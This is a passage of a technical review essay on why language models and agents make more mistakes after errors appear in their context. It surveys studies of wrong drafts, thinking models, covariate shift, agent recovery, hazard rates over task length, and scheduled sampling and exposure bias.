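Warning models about the errors doesn't reliably help, which suggests that they aren't merely failing to notice them. Cheng and colleagues rewrote their prompt to state several times, in capitals, that the draft was incorrect and that the model must not copy its final answer. On AIME 2024, the warning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 41.3% to 48.8%, still well short of the 65.0% it scored with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5%, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 43.8% to 25.0%.

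The warning did work on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where five of six models scored higher than with no draft. At least part of that gain probably came from the warning ruling out one option, which makes it easier to choose among the rest. On the Game of 24, new answers still resembled the draft after the warning.

Even when a model found the error itself, it sometimes still did worse than it did without the draft. Cheng and colleagues looked at the runs in which the model correctly declared the draft wrong before solving the problem. In those runs on AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5%, compared with 51.9% without a draft, while Nvidia's Nemotron-32B scored 93.3%, up from 83.8%. This selection favours runs in which the model was already doing well, so Nemotron's gain may not be real, and GPT-OSS-20B's loss is more striking because it occurred despite that advantage.

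More informative feedback seems to help more. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two small open models retry problems with their own last answer in the context. The models repeated the same wrong answer 62.8% of the time without feedback and 35.9% of the time with it. For mathematics problems, the feedback was only a verdict, but for code it included error messages and the failed tests.

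They then gave each model 24 attempts per problem, with feedback after each one and a fresh start every five attempts. Qwen3-8B solved 80.8% of problems at least once, compared with 77.4% when it made 24 independent attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 84.5% and 78.2%. Both models did slightly worse when they saw the feedback without the answer it referred to. Keeping a model's own wrong answer in the context can therefore help when a test or a user reports what is wrong with it. This is compatible with the drops Cheng and colleagues found, because they measured the average accuracy of single attempts, whereas here a problem counted as solved if any of the 24 attempts succeeded.

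### Does thinking remove the effect?

Sinha and colleagues repeated their turn-100 test on Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. Accuracy stayed level whatever the share of errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In Gemma 3 models told to reason step by step, accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Unlike the Gemma 3 models, the Qwen3 models had been trained with RL to think before answering. The software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, leaving only the answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that either difference could explain why earlier errors didn't lower the Qwen3 models' accuracy.

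But the two are not enough, even together. Cheng and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models with thinking on and removed the reasoning traces from the drafts, leaving the written solutions. Both models lost accuracy on nearly every benchmark, often by more than 20 percentage points.

The more likely explanation is the difference between the tasks. In the running sum, each turn asks for something new, and all the words the user has named are still in the context. A model that can reason before answering can add up the numbers for those words from the beginning and ignore its own earlier totals. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. In the experiments on drafts, the model has to solve the same problem as the incorrect draft, and the prompt tells it to read that draft closely.

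Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction to read closely for three models on three benchmarks, and the models still did worse than with no draft in nearly every case, so the instruction is not the whole cause. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, scored 58.2% on GPQA with no draft, 38.2% with a draft but no instruction, and 35.7% with both.

| Study | Task after the errors | Earlier reasoning in context? | Result for thinking models |
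|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Next step of a running sum | No, only the totals | No loss in Qwen3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Same problem again | No, only the written solution | Large losses in most open models, small ones in GPT-5 and Gemini |
| Nam and colleagues | Same problem again | No, only the answer | Loss in Gemini 2.5 Pro, with limited thinking |
| Amit and colleagues | Next part of the same answer | Yes, in the same output | Accuracy falls as earlier errors increase (correlation only) |

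The amount of thinking may also matter. Nam and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2,048 tokens of thinking, and its accuracy on the shape problems fell clearly after wrong answers. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the same model's accuracy fell from 100% to 95% on AIME 2024 with one wrong draft and didn't fall on HMMT 2025. The problems and prompts also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

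Amit and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no more resilient to earlier mistakes than other models, because in both groups the next part of an answer is less likely to be correct as the share of earlier errors rises. This evidence is weaker than their DNA experiment because they didn't edit the answers, and an input that is hard for a model will produce errors both early and late. Reasoning models have also often worked out much of the answer before they start writing it, so one mistake in the reasoning can appear in several places in the answer without one written error causing the next. The result therefore gives little reason to doubt Sinha and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are immune on the running sum.

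None of these studies varied both the task and the presence of earlier reasoning for the same thinking model. Until one does, the best reading is that thinking protects a model from the effect of errors in its context when it can get the next step right without relying on its earlier answers, but less so when it retries a problem it has already seen answered wrongly.

An agent's work falls between these cases. In the discount example, turn 12 is a new step, like the next word in the running sum, but it depends on the agent's conclusion at turn 5 about which file was in use. The agent could recheck that conclusion by opening both files, much as a thinking model can add up all the numbers again. But rechecking every earlier conclusion in a large repository takes much more work than redoing a sum, so immunity on the running sum is weak evidence of immunity in agents.

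### Planted errors and the model's own

Most of the errors in these experiments did not come from the model being tested. Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the transcript. Cheng and colleagues used drafts from the three open models that did best on each benchmark, so Qwen3-32B sometimes saw its own drafts, but GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5 never saw theirs. Nam and colleagues chose wrong options at random for the multiple-choice tests. For the programming and shape problems, they used each model's own most common mistake if it had made one, but repeated it in a way that may never happen in a real conversation.

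Experiments with planted errors could underestimate or overestimate the effect of a model's own errors. A model finds its own mistakes plausible, which may make them harder to reject than a random wrong option. But it also makes them mostly on problems it finds hard, where it would often fail with a clean context too. Chen and colleagues found that when a model answered MATH-500 problems repeatedly, with no earlier attempt in the context, 47% of its wrong answers still repeated an earlier wrong answer. The rate was 62.8% when the last answer was visible, so some of that repetition would have happened anyway.

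Amit and colleagues tested self-generated errors most directly in the half of the DNA experiment where they corrected a model's real mistakes. On average, the corrections raised the chance of a correct next letter by about 12 percentage points, while planting errors lowered it by about 23. The model's own errors were therefore doing harm just by being in the context. This is one artificial task, and it would be useful to make the same edits to the transcripts of coding agents.

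Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answer, with the previous version in the context each time. Its accuracy gradually fell. A majority vote over independent answers from the same model became more accurate as the number of answers grew. Every error in the revision test was the model's own, but they had chosen a model that was especially vulnerable to wrong drafts.

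*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025), as summarised by Nam and colleagues, studied a more natural case in which a user reveals the details of a task over several turns. The model often commits to an answer before it has enough information, then fails to recover even when it has everything it needs by the last turn. The mistakes are genuine, but receiving the information in pieces could itself make the task harder.

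For agents, the evidence is only descriptive. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and looked for runs in which the agent kept building on or repeating its earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that need tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based simulation of household chores). They judged this by reading, without corrected transcripts for comparison. An agent might also repeat a failed action because it doesn't know what else to try.

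Models also err more after seeing errors in the user's message. When Nam and colleagues put the wrong answer there instead of in the assistant's earlier turns, frontier models lost slightly more accuracy on the shape problems (39% against 37%) and more on programming (45% against 36%). On controversial questions, the assistant's earlier turns had the larger effect. Models switched sides in 28% of answers after seeing the opposite view as their own earlier reply, and in 18% after a user expressed it.

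Resisting planted errors may also be a different skill from recovering from one's own. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with planted mistakes. The training made the models much more accurate after such mistakes, but didn't reliably help them improve over successive attempts of their own.

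## Is the cause covariate shift or something else?

Models make more errors after they see errors in their context, but most of the experiments that show this don't isolate the cause. At least four causes are possible, and training on the model's own mistakes would help with some more than others.

### Four explanations

In imitation-learning theory, mistakes compound because of covariate shift. After a mistake, the student acts badly because the situation is unfamiliar. If this is right, any unfamiliar history should make mistakes more likely, even a correct one that another model wrote in a different style. Training that covers the states after mistakes should also reduce the problem.

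Another explanation is in-context imitation, in which the model uses the history to predict what kind of text comes next. Sinha and colleagues trace self-conditioning to the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. If so, familiar errors should do as much harm as strange ones, and new errors should resemble old ones. Adding mistakes to the training data would then weaken the habit of imitating errors only if corrections followed them, and would strengthen it if more mistakes followed.

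The cause may also be damage to the environment, like the feature the discount agent built on the wrong file. Correcting the transcript then wouldn't help, and even a fresh agent would struggle in the same repository.

Finally, early and late errors may share a cause, without one leading to the other. An agent that doesn't understand how a shop's code calculates discounts may edit the wrong file at turn 5 and write a useless test at turn 6 for the same reason. This would be a selection effect, because runs with early errors are disproportionately on hard tasks, which also produce late errors. If this explanation is right, correcting the early error would leave later ones as common as before.

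More than one of these can be true of the same run.

### How far students drift from their teachers

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured covariate shift in coding agents. Two student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had been trained to imitate trajectories from a teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers picked ten software bugs at random and collected 50 runs from each model.

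At every turn, they fed the whole history so far to an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers (here 4,096) so that similar texts get similar lists. They drew groups of ten histories from the same turn and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each group, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. They then computed the Fréchet distance $d$ between each student group and each teacher group, and averaged the results. In its standard form this is

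$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_T \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_T - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma_T)^{1/2}\right).$$

The first term measures how far apart the average histories are, and the second measures how differently the histories spread around those averages.

Cloning did not keep either student in its teacher's states. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until about turn 30, and then kept rising steadily. Groups drawn from the teacher's own runs stayed very close to one another, so random variation between runs can't explain the drift.

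But the distance doesn't show that the drift did any harm. Two good programmers can find the same bug by reading different files. Because each embedding covers the whole history, a harmless difference at turn 11 is still in the text at turn 40. The late turns also include only runs that haven't finished, so if the teacher fixes the easy bugs quickly, the comparison at turn 40 may be between the teacher's hardest cases and student runs that are stuck. The students' base models had also read a lot of code and many error messages before cloning began, so a history that differs from the teacher's can still be familiar to them. A more direct test would compare runs on the same bug and check whether those that had drifted further by turn 20 failed more often.

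Training results are better evidence that covariate shift does harm. The students improved more when their data included the teacher's continuations of the students' own runs than when it contained only complete teacher runs. But in-context imitation would also produce this result, since those continuations show mistakes followed by repairs.

### Signs of imitation

The planted-error experiments give some support to imitation as the cause. On the Game of 24, models' new answers resembled the wrong draft even when the models were told it was wrong. Unfamiliar input would explain why a model errs, but not why its error resembles the earlier one. Unfamiliarity also fits poorly with the running-sum task, where a wrong total looks no stranger than the right one because both are numbers in the expected format.

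Agents often repeat themselves too. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failures of their 32-billion-parameter student by cause. It judged that 58% of the failed runs that never submitted a patch had got stuck in a loop. Such loops may come from imitation, but an agent that has nothing else to try would also repeat itself.

The same ambiguity affects Sinha and colleagues' estimate that between a fifth and a half of failures on three agent benchmarks resemble self-conditioning. The categories they counted included plans that were illogical "because of prior errors" and agents that misjudged their progress from their own earlier output. An agent in a damaged environment, or one facing a task beyond its ability, could fit the same categories. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that even judging whether a single step is correct is subjective on these benchmarks, so the percentages are best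 read as a rough guide to how often the pattern appears, whatever causes it.

### Damage and difficulty

Environment damage can explain only some failures, because many agents fail without damaging much. None of the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined changed a shared or outside system. The errors mostly spread through false information, which agents in 74 runs kept in their working state and reused. In 68 runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. Some agents responded to signs of trouble, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the false information.

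Claude annotated these runs, and its annotations were not checked against those of human annotators. The runs came from question answering and sandboxed programming, where there is little to damage, so environment damage probably matters more for agents that spend hours editing one repository.

Selection is harder to rule out. Wang and colleagues cite an early coding agent, built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Self-conditioning would produce this drop, but so would differences in difficulty, because an edit that is hard enough to fail once is more likely to fail again. In 26 of Wang and colleagues' own 95 runs, a second agent error with a separate cause also contributed to the failure, which is easy to explain if the task was too hard.

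A comparison within tasks removes some of this problem. On Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools, a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the standard solution path if the previous call was off it too, with model and task held fixed. Wang and colleagues treat this as support for a causal effect. But an agent that has left the standard path may need several unusual calls to get back, so the second deviation isn't necessarily a second mistake. Wang and colleagues also cite work in which failure predictors got almost all of their apparent accuracy from distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. Early in a run, the predictors did little better than chance at identifying which attempts at the same task would fail.

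### How often agents recover

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found that agents often recover from mistakes without help. They identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operate websites and desktop programs. This suggests that the worst case in imitation-learning theory, in which an agent does not recover from its first mistake, is not typical.

Two language models independently annotated each run, marking where each error began, where the agent first showed it had noticed, and where it recovered. For every error, they also had to state what would count as recovery, such as the right text appearing in the right field. Three researchers then separately checked every annotation. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the entire run and settled the labels by discussion. The researchers could see the models' labels while checking, which may have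 made them more likely to agree with those labels.

| Agent's model | Tasks | Errors | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 32.8% |

The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and browser tasks and three on the web tasks, though the slowest took 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also recovered more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the tasks where all three desktop models made errors (64.4% against 43.8%), so easier tasks don't explain its advantage.

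An error that an agent fixes within two steps can't have left it in a state it doesn't know how to handle. This weakens the case for covariate shift as a general explanation, but it is less relevant to the 678 errors from which no agent recovered. A repair in the history may also serve as a good example for the agent to imitate. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. In-context imitation would produce this gap, but so would a simpler cause, which is that some types of error are always easy to fix.

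Recovering from every error was correlated with completing the task. Among the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. The 39-point gap between all and none is not a good estimate of the benefit of recovery, because easy tasks are both easier to recover on and easier to complete. The middle group includes only runs with at least two errors, so its tasks were probably harder than average. Some of the recorded errors can't have mattered much, since agents completed about a fifth of the tasks on which they never recovered.

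### Does the risk of failure rise during a task?

If mistakes make later mistakes more likely, one might expect an agent's risk of failure to rise as it works. Researchers have looked for this in data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks and estimates how long each task takes a person. METR summarises a model by its time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) stresses that a four-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI can work alone for four hours.

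Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard rate, meaning the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far, is constant. This is the formula $p^t$ for a constant error rate, with minutes of human work in place of steps:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks therefore completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any failure is fatal, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

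Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same kind of data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^\kappa}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and $\kappa$ determines whether the hazard rises ($\kappa > 1$), stays constant ($\kappa = 1$) or falls ($\kappa < 1$) with time. $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis because of these results in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With $\kappa = 0.6$, the agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard.

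A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard even if the agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works through a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of its tasks and four hours on the rest, with a constant hazard within each task. It will complete 45% of one-hour tasks. If the hazard were also the same for every task, the agent would complete 20% of two-hour tasks, but it actually completes 36%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier kind. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote in 2025, and Hamilton noted that length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in the data.

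Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the problem is unavoidable. No curve of either of the two forms that researchers usually fit, however precisely they measure it, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs give more information, because two runs of the same task share its difficulty. Suppose that a task's accumulated hazard grows as $t^k$, multiplied by a difficulty that varies between tasks but doesn't depend on length. Two runs must then survive twice the hazard of one, which gives

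$$P(\text{both runs succeed at length } t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t).$$

If the chance that two runs both succeed on one-hour tasks equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a two-hour task, then $k = 1$ and the hazard is constant. If it instead equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a 1.4-hour task, then $k = 2$ and the hazard rises as the task goes on.

Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. In the newer of two data releases, nine of the ten strongest models had confidence intervals that lay entirely in the range indicating a rising hazard. None of the ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, so the evidence for a rise is fragile.

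It also depends on the first hour of an eight-hour task being as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this on a chain of simple calculations, in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Three other sets of problems, including one with a different model, gave the same result. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop in accuracy, although they added only 144 tokens on Qwen3-8B.

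This experiment also shows that accuracy can fall without any earlier mistake. Among runs that had every previous step right, Qwen3-8B failed somewhere in steps 19–24 in 1.8% of runs of the short task and 13.4% of runs of the long one. Neither covariate shift after errors nor imitation of errors can explain that difference, since the earlier answers contained no errors.

The same distinction helps explain a result from Khanal and colleagues. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task were four short ones in a row, the model should complete $0.758^4$, or 33%, of long tasks, but it completed 22.2%. They read the shortfall as a sign that agents persist in their errors. Yet if failing any part fails the task, the agent's behaviour after that failure can't reduce the figure below 33%. Either small slips that didn't fail one part made the next part harder, or the parts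 of long tasks were harder to begin with. Another of their results points to the second possibility. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of the longest.

It is therefore still unknown whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays flat within a real task. Even a clear answer wouldn't identify the cause, because an agent with a strong tendency to imitate its own errors would still show a flat risk on tasks where the first error is fatal.

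### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could pause the discount agent at turn 12 and copy its transcript and repository. In different copies, they could rewrite the transcript to describe the right edit, restore the repository to the state that edit would have produced, do both, or do neither. Running the agent many times from each of these four starting points would give four success rates on the same task.

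| Transcript | Repository | What the success rate reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Healed | Restored | Difficulty of the remaining work, plus any effect of length |
| Real | Restored | The same, plus harm from errors in the transcript |
| Healed | Damaged | The same, plus harm from the environment |
| Real | Damaged | All of these together, as in the original run |

If selection alone explained the differences, the four rates would be equal. But the two middle rows are hard to interpret because the transcript describes edits that the repository doesn't contain, which could confuse the agent or alert it to the problem. A message saying that someone has restored the files would remove the contradiction, but it might also make the agent more careful.

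Existing work covers only parts of this design. Sinha and colleagues corrected the errors in transcripts, but in a task with no environment to damage. Wang and colleagues judged whether restoring an agent's state would have been enough, but didn't rerun the agents. Zhao restarted the calculation at step 25 from the correct value, and the error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. The restart also removed the model's earlier reasoning and shortened the lists, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

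Healing a transcript can't separate covariate shift from imitation, because it makes the history both more familiar and more accurate. Researchers would need to vary the history's author and its correctness separately. They could give the student correct and incorrect histories, some its own and some from another model, on tasks it can normally complete. If unfamiliarity causes the harm, the other model's histories should hurt performance even when they are correct. If imitation causes it, incorrect histories should hurt performance whichever model wrote them. The two models' errors would need to be equally serious and equally easy to spot, since another model's mistakes may look more obviously wrong to the student. If the other model's correct histories were harmless, exposure to unfamiliar states would matter less in training than examples of what to do after a mistake.

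## Did scheduled sampling work?

Scheduled sampling is the best-known attempt to train language models on their own mistakes one token at a time. It improved some early systems but never became standard for large language models. During training, it replaces some input tokens with the model's own predictions but leaves the target tokens unchanged, so it can teach the wrong response to a mistake. Researchers also disagree about how serious the problem of compounding mistakes is.

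### Teacher forcing

Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of a training text from the real tokens before it, whatever it predicted earlier. Suppose the text is "She drank a glass of water" and the model predicts "some" after "She drank". It still receives "a" before predicting the next word. When the trained model writes, it has to predict each token from the ones it has already written. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is a case of behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, which makes exposure bias a token-level form of covariate shift.

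### How scheduled sampling works

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed replacing some of the real tokens with the model's own. Before each prediction, the software flips a weighted coin. With probability $\epsilon_i$ it feeds the model the real previous token, and otherwise it feeds a token that the model produced for that position. Here $i$ counts training updates, and $\epsilon_i$ is not an error rate. The loss at position $t$ is

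$$-\log p(y_t \mid \tilde{y}_1, \ldots, \tilde{y}_{t-1}, x),$$

where $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the real token and the $\tilde{y}$ are the mixture of real and generated tokens.

An untrained model produces nearly random tokens, so $\epsilon_i$ starts high and falls over training. Bengio and colleagues suggest three schedules:

- Linear: $\epsilon_i = \max(\epsilon_{\min},\, k - ci)$.
- Exponential: $\epsilon_i = k^i$, with $k < 1$.
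- Inverse sigmoid: $\epsilon_i = k/(k + e^{i/k})$, with $k \ge 1$.

With $k = 1{,}000$, the inverse sigmoid is still at 98% after 3,000 updates, reaches 50% after about 6,900 and is down to 11% after 9,000. Exponential decay with $k = 0.9999$ reaches 50% at about the same point but falls fastest at the start.

Scheduled sampling was tested on recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts, and F1 measures how well a predicted grammatical structure matches the correct one.

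| Task | Measure | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | Own tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | BLEU (higher is better) | 28.8 | 30.6 | 11.2 |
| Grammatical parsing | F1 (higher is better) | 86.5 | 88.1 | Often invalid |
| Speech recognition | Error rate (lower is better) | 46.0% | 34.5% | 35.8% |

The speech result comes from the best of three schedules. Bengio and colleagues also used the method in the system that won the 2015 MSCOCO image-captioning competition.

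Some of the benefit did not come from training on the model's own mistakes. One captioning run replaced real words with random words from the vocabulary instead of the model's own predictions. This gave about a fifth of scheduled sampling's gain on BLEU and about half of its gain on CIDEr. Any noise in the context seems to help a little, perhaps by making the model rely less on the exact previous words.

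### The target that doesn't change

Suppose the model's prediction, "some", replaces "a" in the training text. The text is now "She drank some", and a good next word would be "water". But the target is still "glass", the fourth word of the original, so training makes "She drank some glass" more probable. In the discount example, the same method would train an agent that had just edited the leftover file to continue as the teacher did after editing the right file.

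DAgger avoids this by asking the teacher for a new label after each deviation. A teacher who saw "She drank some" could answer "water". With a collection of texts, there is no teacher to provide new labels. Bengio and colleagues mention an earlier parsing method, by Goldberg and Nivre, that does adjust its targets to the model's previous decisions.

The original target is sometimes still correct after the model makes a mistake. In the speech task, the model labels each short slice of a recording, and the right label depends on the sound, not on the model's earlier labels. This may be why scheduled sampling helped most on that task.

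### Huszár's proof

Huszár (2015) proved in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that the fixed target causes an error that remains even with unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution. The proof uses sequences of two symbols. Let $P_1$ be the true distribution of the first symbol, $P_2$ the overall distribution of the second, and $P_{2|z}$ the distribution of the second when the first is $z$, and let $Q$ denote the model's versions of these.

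If the software feeds the real first symbol, the model learns $P_{2|z}$ as usual. If it feeds a sampled symbol, that symbol has no connection with the pair from which the target came. The target is then just a draw from $P_2$. Up to a constant, the objective is

$$\mathrm{KL}[P_1 \Vert Q_1] + \epsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_1} \mathrm{KL}[P_{2|z} \Vert Q_{2|z}] + (1-\epsilon)\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q_1} \mathrm{KL}[P_2 \Vert Q_{2|z}].$$

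The last two terms pull $Q_{2|z}$ towards different distributions. If the model has learned the first symbol correctly, the best compromise is

$$Q_{2|z} = \epsilon P_{2|z} + (1-\epsilon) P_2.$$

This equals the true distribution only if $\epsilon = 1$ (teacher forcing) or the second symbol doesn't depend on the first. Statisticians call such a method inconsistent.

Suppose that half of all texts are "good morning" and half are "thank you". A model trained with teacher forcing learns that "morning" always follows "good". With $\epsilon$ at one half, the best model under scheduled sampling follows "good" with "morning" 75% of the time and "you" 25% of the time. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, both probabilities approach 50%.

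Huszár concludes that the method pushes a model to learn which symbols are common at each position and to ignore the text before them. The speech experiment gives some evidence of this. When Bengio and colleagues fed the correct previous labels to the model trained only on its own labels, its error rate was still 34.6%, compared with 15.0% for the teacher-forced model. They inferred that it "effectively ignores its own predictions". This prevents a model from copying its earlier errors, but also from building on its earlier work, which an assistant has to do.

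Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling may have won the captioning competition because training stopped before it reached the flawed optimum. The input probably matters as well. When the model works from an image or a recording, every distribution in the proof is conditioned on that input. The more the input determines the output, the less the previous tokens add and the smaller the error. With no input, the error should be larger. Consistent with this, scheduled sampling did worse than teacher forcing in *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), where small models were trained to write news sentences with no input. It scored 12.1 on a version of BLEU that measures quality, compared with 15.4 for teacher forcing. Most requests to an assistant have many good answers, so much of the output depends on what the assistant has already written.

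### How serious is exposure bias?

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019) found that exposure bias did very little harm, which weakens the case for repairing scheduled sampling. He, Zhang and colleagues gave a transformer trained on Wikipedia the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by a passage of 20 to 60 tokens that was either real or written by the model, and then had it write another 20. Its scores on standard measures of quality and diversity were less than 1% better after real text, and the gap didn't grow when that passage was longer. Human raters, scoring quality from 0 to 5, gave an average of 3.61 after 60 real tokens and 3.59 after 60 of the model's own.

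The model also recovered from much worse text. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the real passage, the BLEU score for the next 20 tokens dropped by 6–9%, but the drop shrank as the model wrote more. They suggest that this self-recovery keeps errors from accumulating.

These tests don't cover everything an assistant does. A continuation of an encyclopaedia article can be fluent without being correct, and the longest passages had about 100 tokens, far fewer than an agent's trajectory. He et al. acknowledge that a model that ignored its context would pass the tests easily.

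*Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that teacher forcing is not a mistake. Because it minimises log loss, it fits the distribution of whole texts, and a model that matched this distribution exactly would continue its own text as well as it continues human text. Schmidt therefore describes exposure bias as a failure to generalise, and the proposed remedies as forms of regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The gain from random words in the captioning experiment supports this view. But real models do not match the distribution exactly, and their predictions could still be worst just after their own errors.

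Arora and colleagues looked for accumulation over longer texts and found it. They gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each and let it continue up to a total of 512. As a stand-in for the true distribution they used another copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia. The error at each token was the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. Let $E_{\text{real}}(l)$ be the total error over $l$ tokens of real text, and $E_{\text{own}}(l)$ the total when the model reads its own text. The excess accumulated error is

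$$100 \times \frac{E_{\text{own}}(l) - E_{\text{real}}(l)}{E_{\text{real}}(l)},$$

which is zero if errors don't accumulate. It came to 61% when GPT-2 always chose the most probable token and 39% when it sampled normally. Because the excess grew almost in proportion to length, the total error grew almost quadratically. Perplexity, the usual test score for language models, can't detect this, since it measures only predictions on real text.

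The total error over 500 tokens was at most 1.7 times the minimum, compared with 500 times in the worst case from imitation-learning theory, so the word "quadratically" makes the result sound worse than it is. Some of the measured error may also come from differences between web writing and Wikipedia, because the reference model, GPT-2, was trained on web pages. He et al. avoided this problem in a second experiment by training a small model on text written by a larger one and comparing the two models' predictions. The distance between the predictions was at most 3% larger after the small model's own text, though this experiment also covered only short passages.

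In-context imitation explains the effect of randomness better than covariate shift does. Making GPT-2's choices more random than normal cut the excess to 25%. If unfamiliar text caused the extra errors, randomness should have increased them, because random choices lead to stranger text. Without any randomness, GPT-2 fell into loops, in one case repeating the same sentence about a naval blockade.

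Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found a larger effect on unfamiliar material. They trained German-to-English translation models on medical texts and tested them on four other kinds of text, including the Koran and film subtitles. Hallucinations, meaning fluent English unrelated to the German, made up 1–2% of translations on medical texts and 33–35% on the others. For example, one model translated a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines."

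On the unfamiliar texts, the models gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability than a random medical sentence only for the first few words. After that the probabilities were about the same, so they did little to steer a model that started badly back to the source. Wang and Sennrich then fine-tuned the models with minimum risk training, which samples whole translations from the model and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another, so most of them remained, and scores on medical texts hardly changed. Minimum risk training also changed the training objective, so reducing exposure bias may not account for the whole improvement.

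He et al. tested their model on the same kind of text it had trained on, which may be why they found so little harm. An assistant working in a company's private code is closer to the translation model that was trained on medical text and tested on the Koran, because it too is working with text unlike its training data.

### The cost of sampling with transformers

Scheduled sampling also became impractical when transformers replaced recurrent networks. With teacher forcing, a transformer can process every position of a text at once, because all the inputs are known in advance. Scheduled sampling prevents this, because the input at one position may be the model's output at the previous one. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues, 2019) measured training speeds on a very small model of 47 steps per second with teacher forcing and 0.13 with scheduled sampling.

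Duckworth and colleagues proposed running the model twice, as did Mihaylova and Martins (2019) in *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers*. The first pass reads the real text and predicts every token in parallel. Some of these predictions then replace real tokens, and the second pass trains on the mixture. This ran at 35 steps per second in Duckworth and colleagues' test. However, the model makes each prediction after real text, so the mixture contains isolated mistakes but never one that follows from an earlier mistake. Duckworth and colleagues prove that repeating the first pass as many times as there are tokens, with every token replaced, produces text the model could have written itself, but the repeated passes take up most of the time saved by predicting in parallel.

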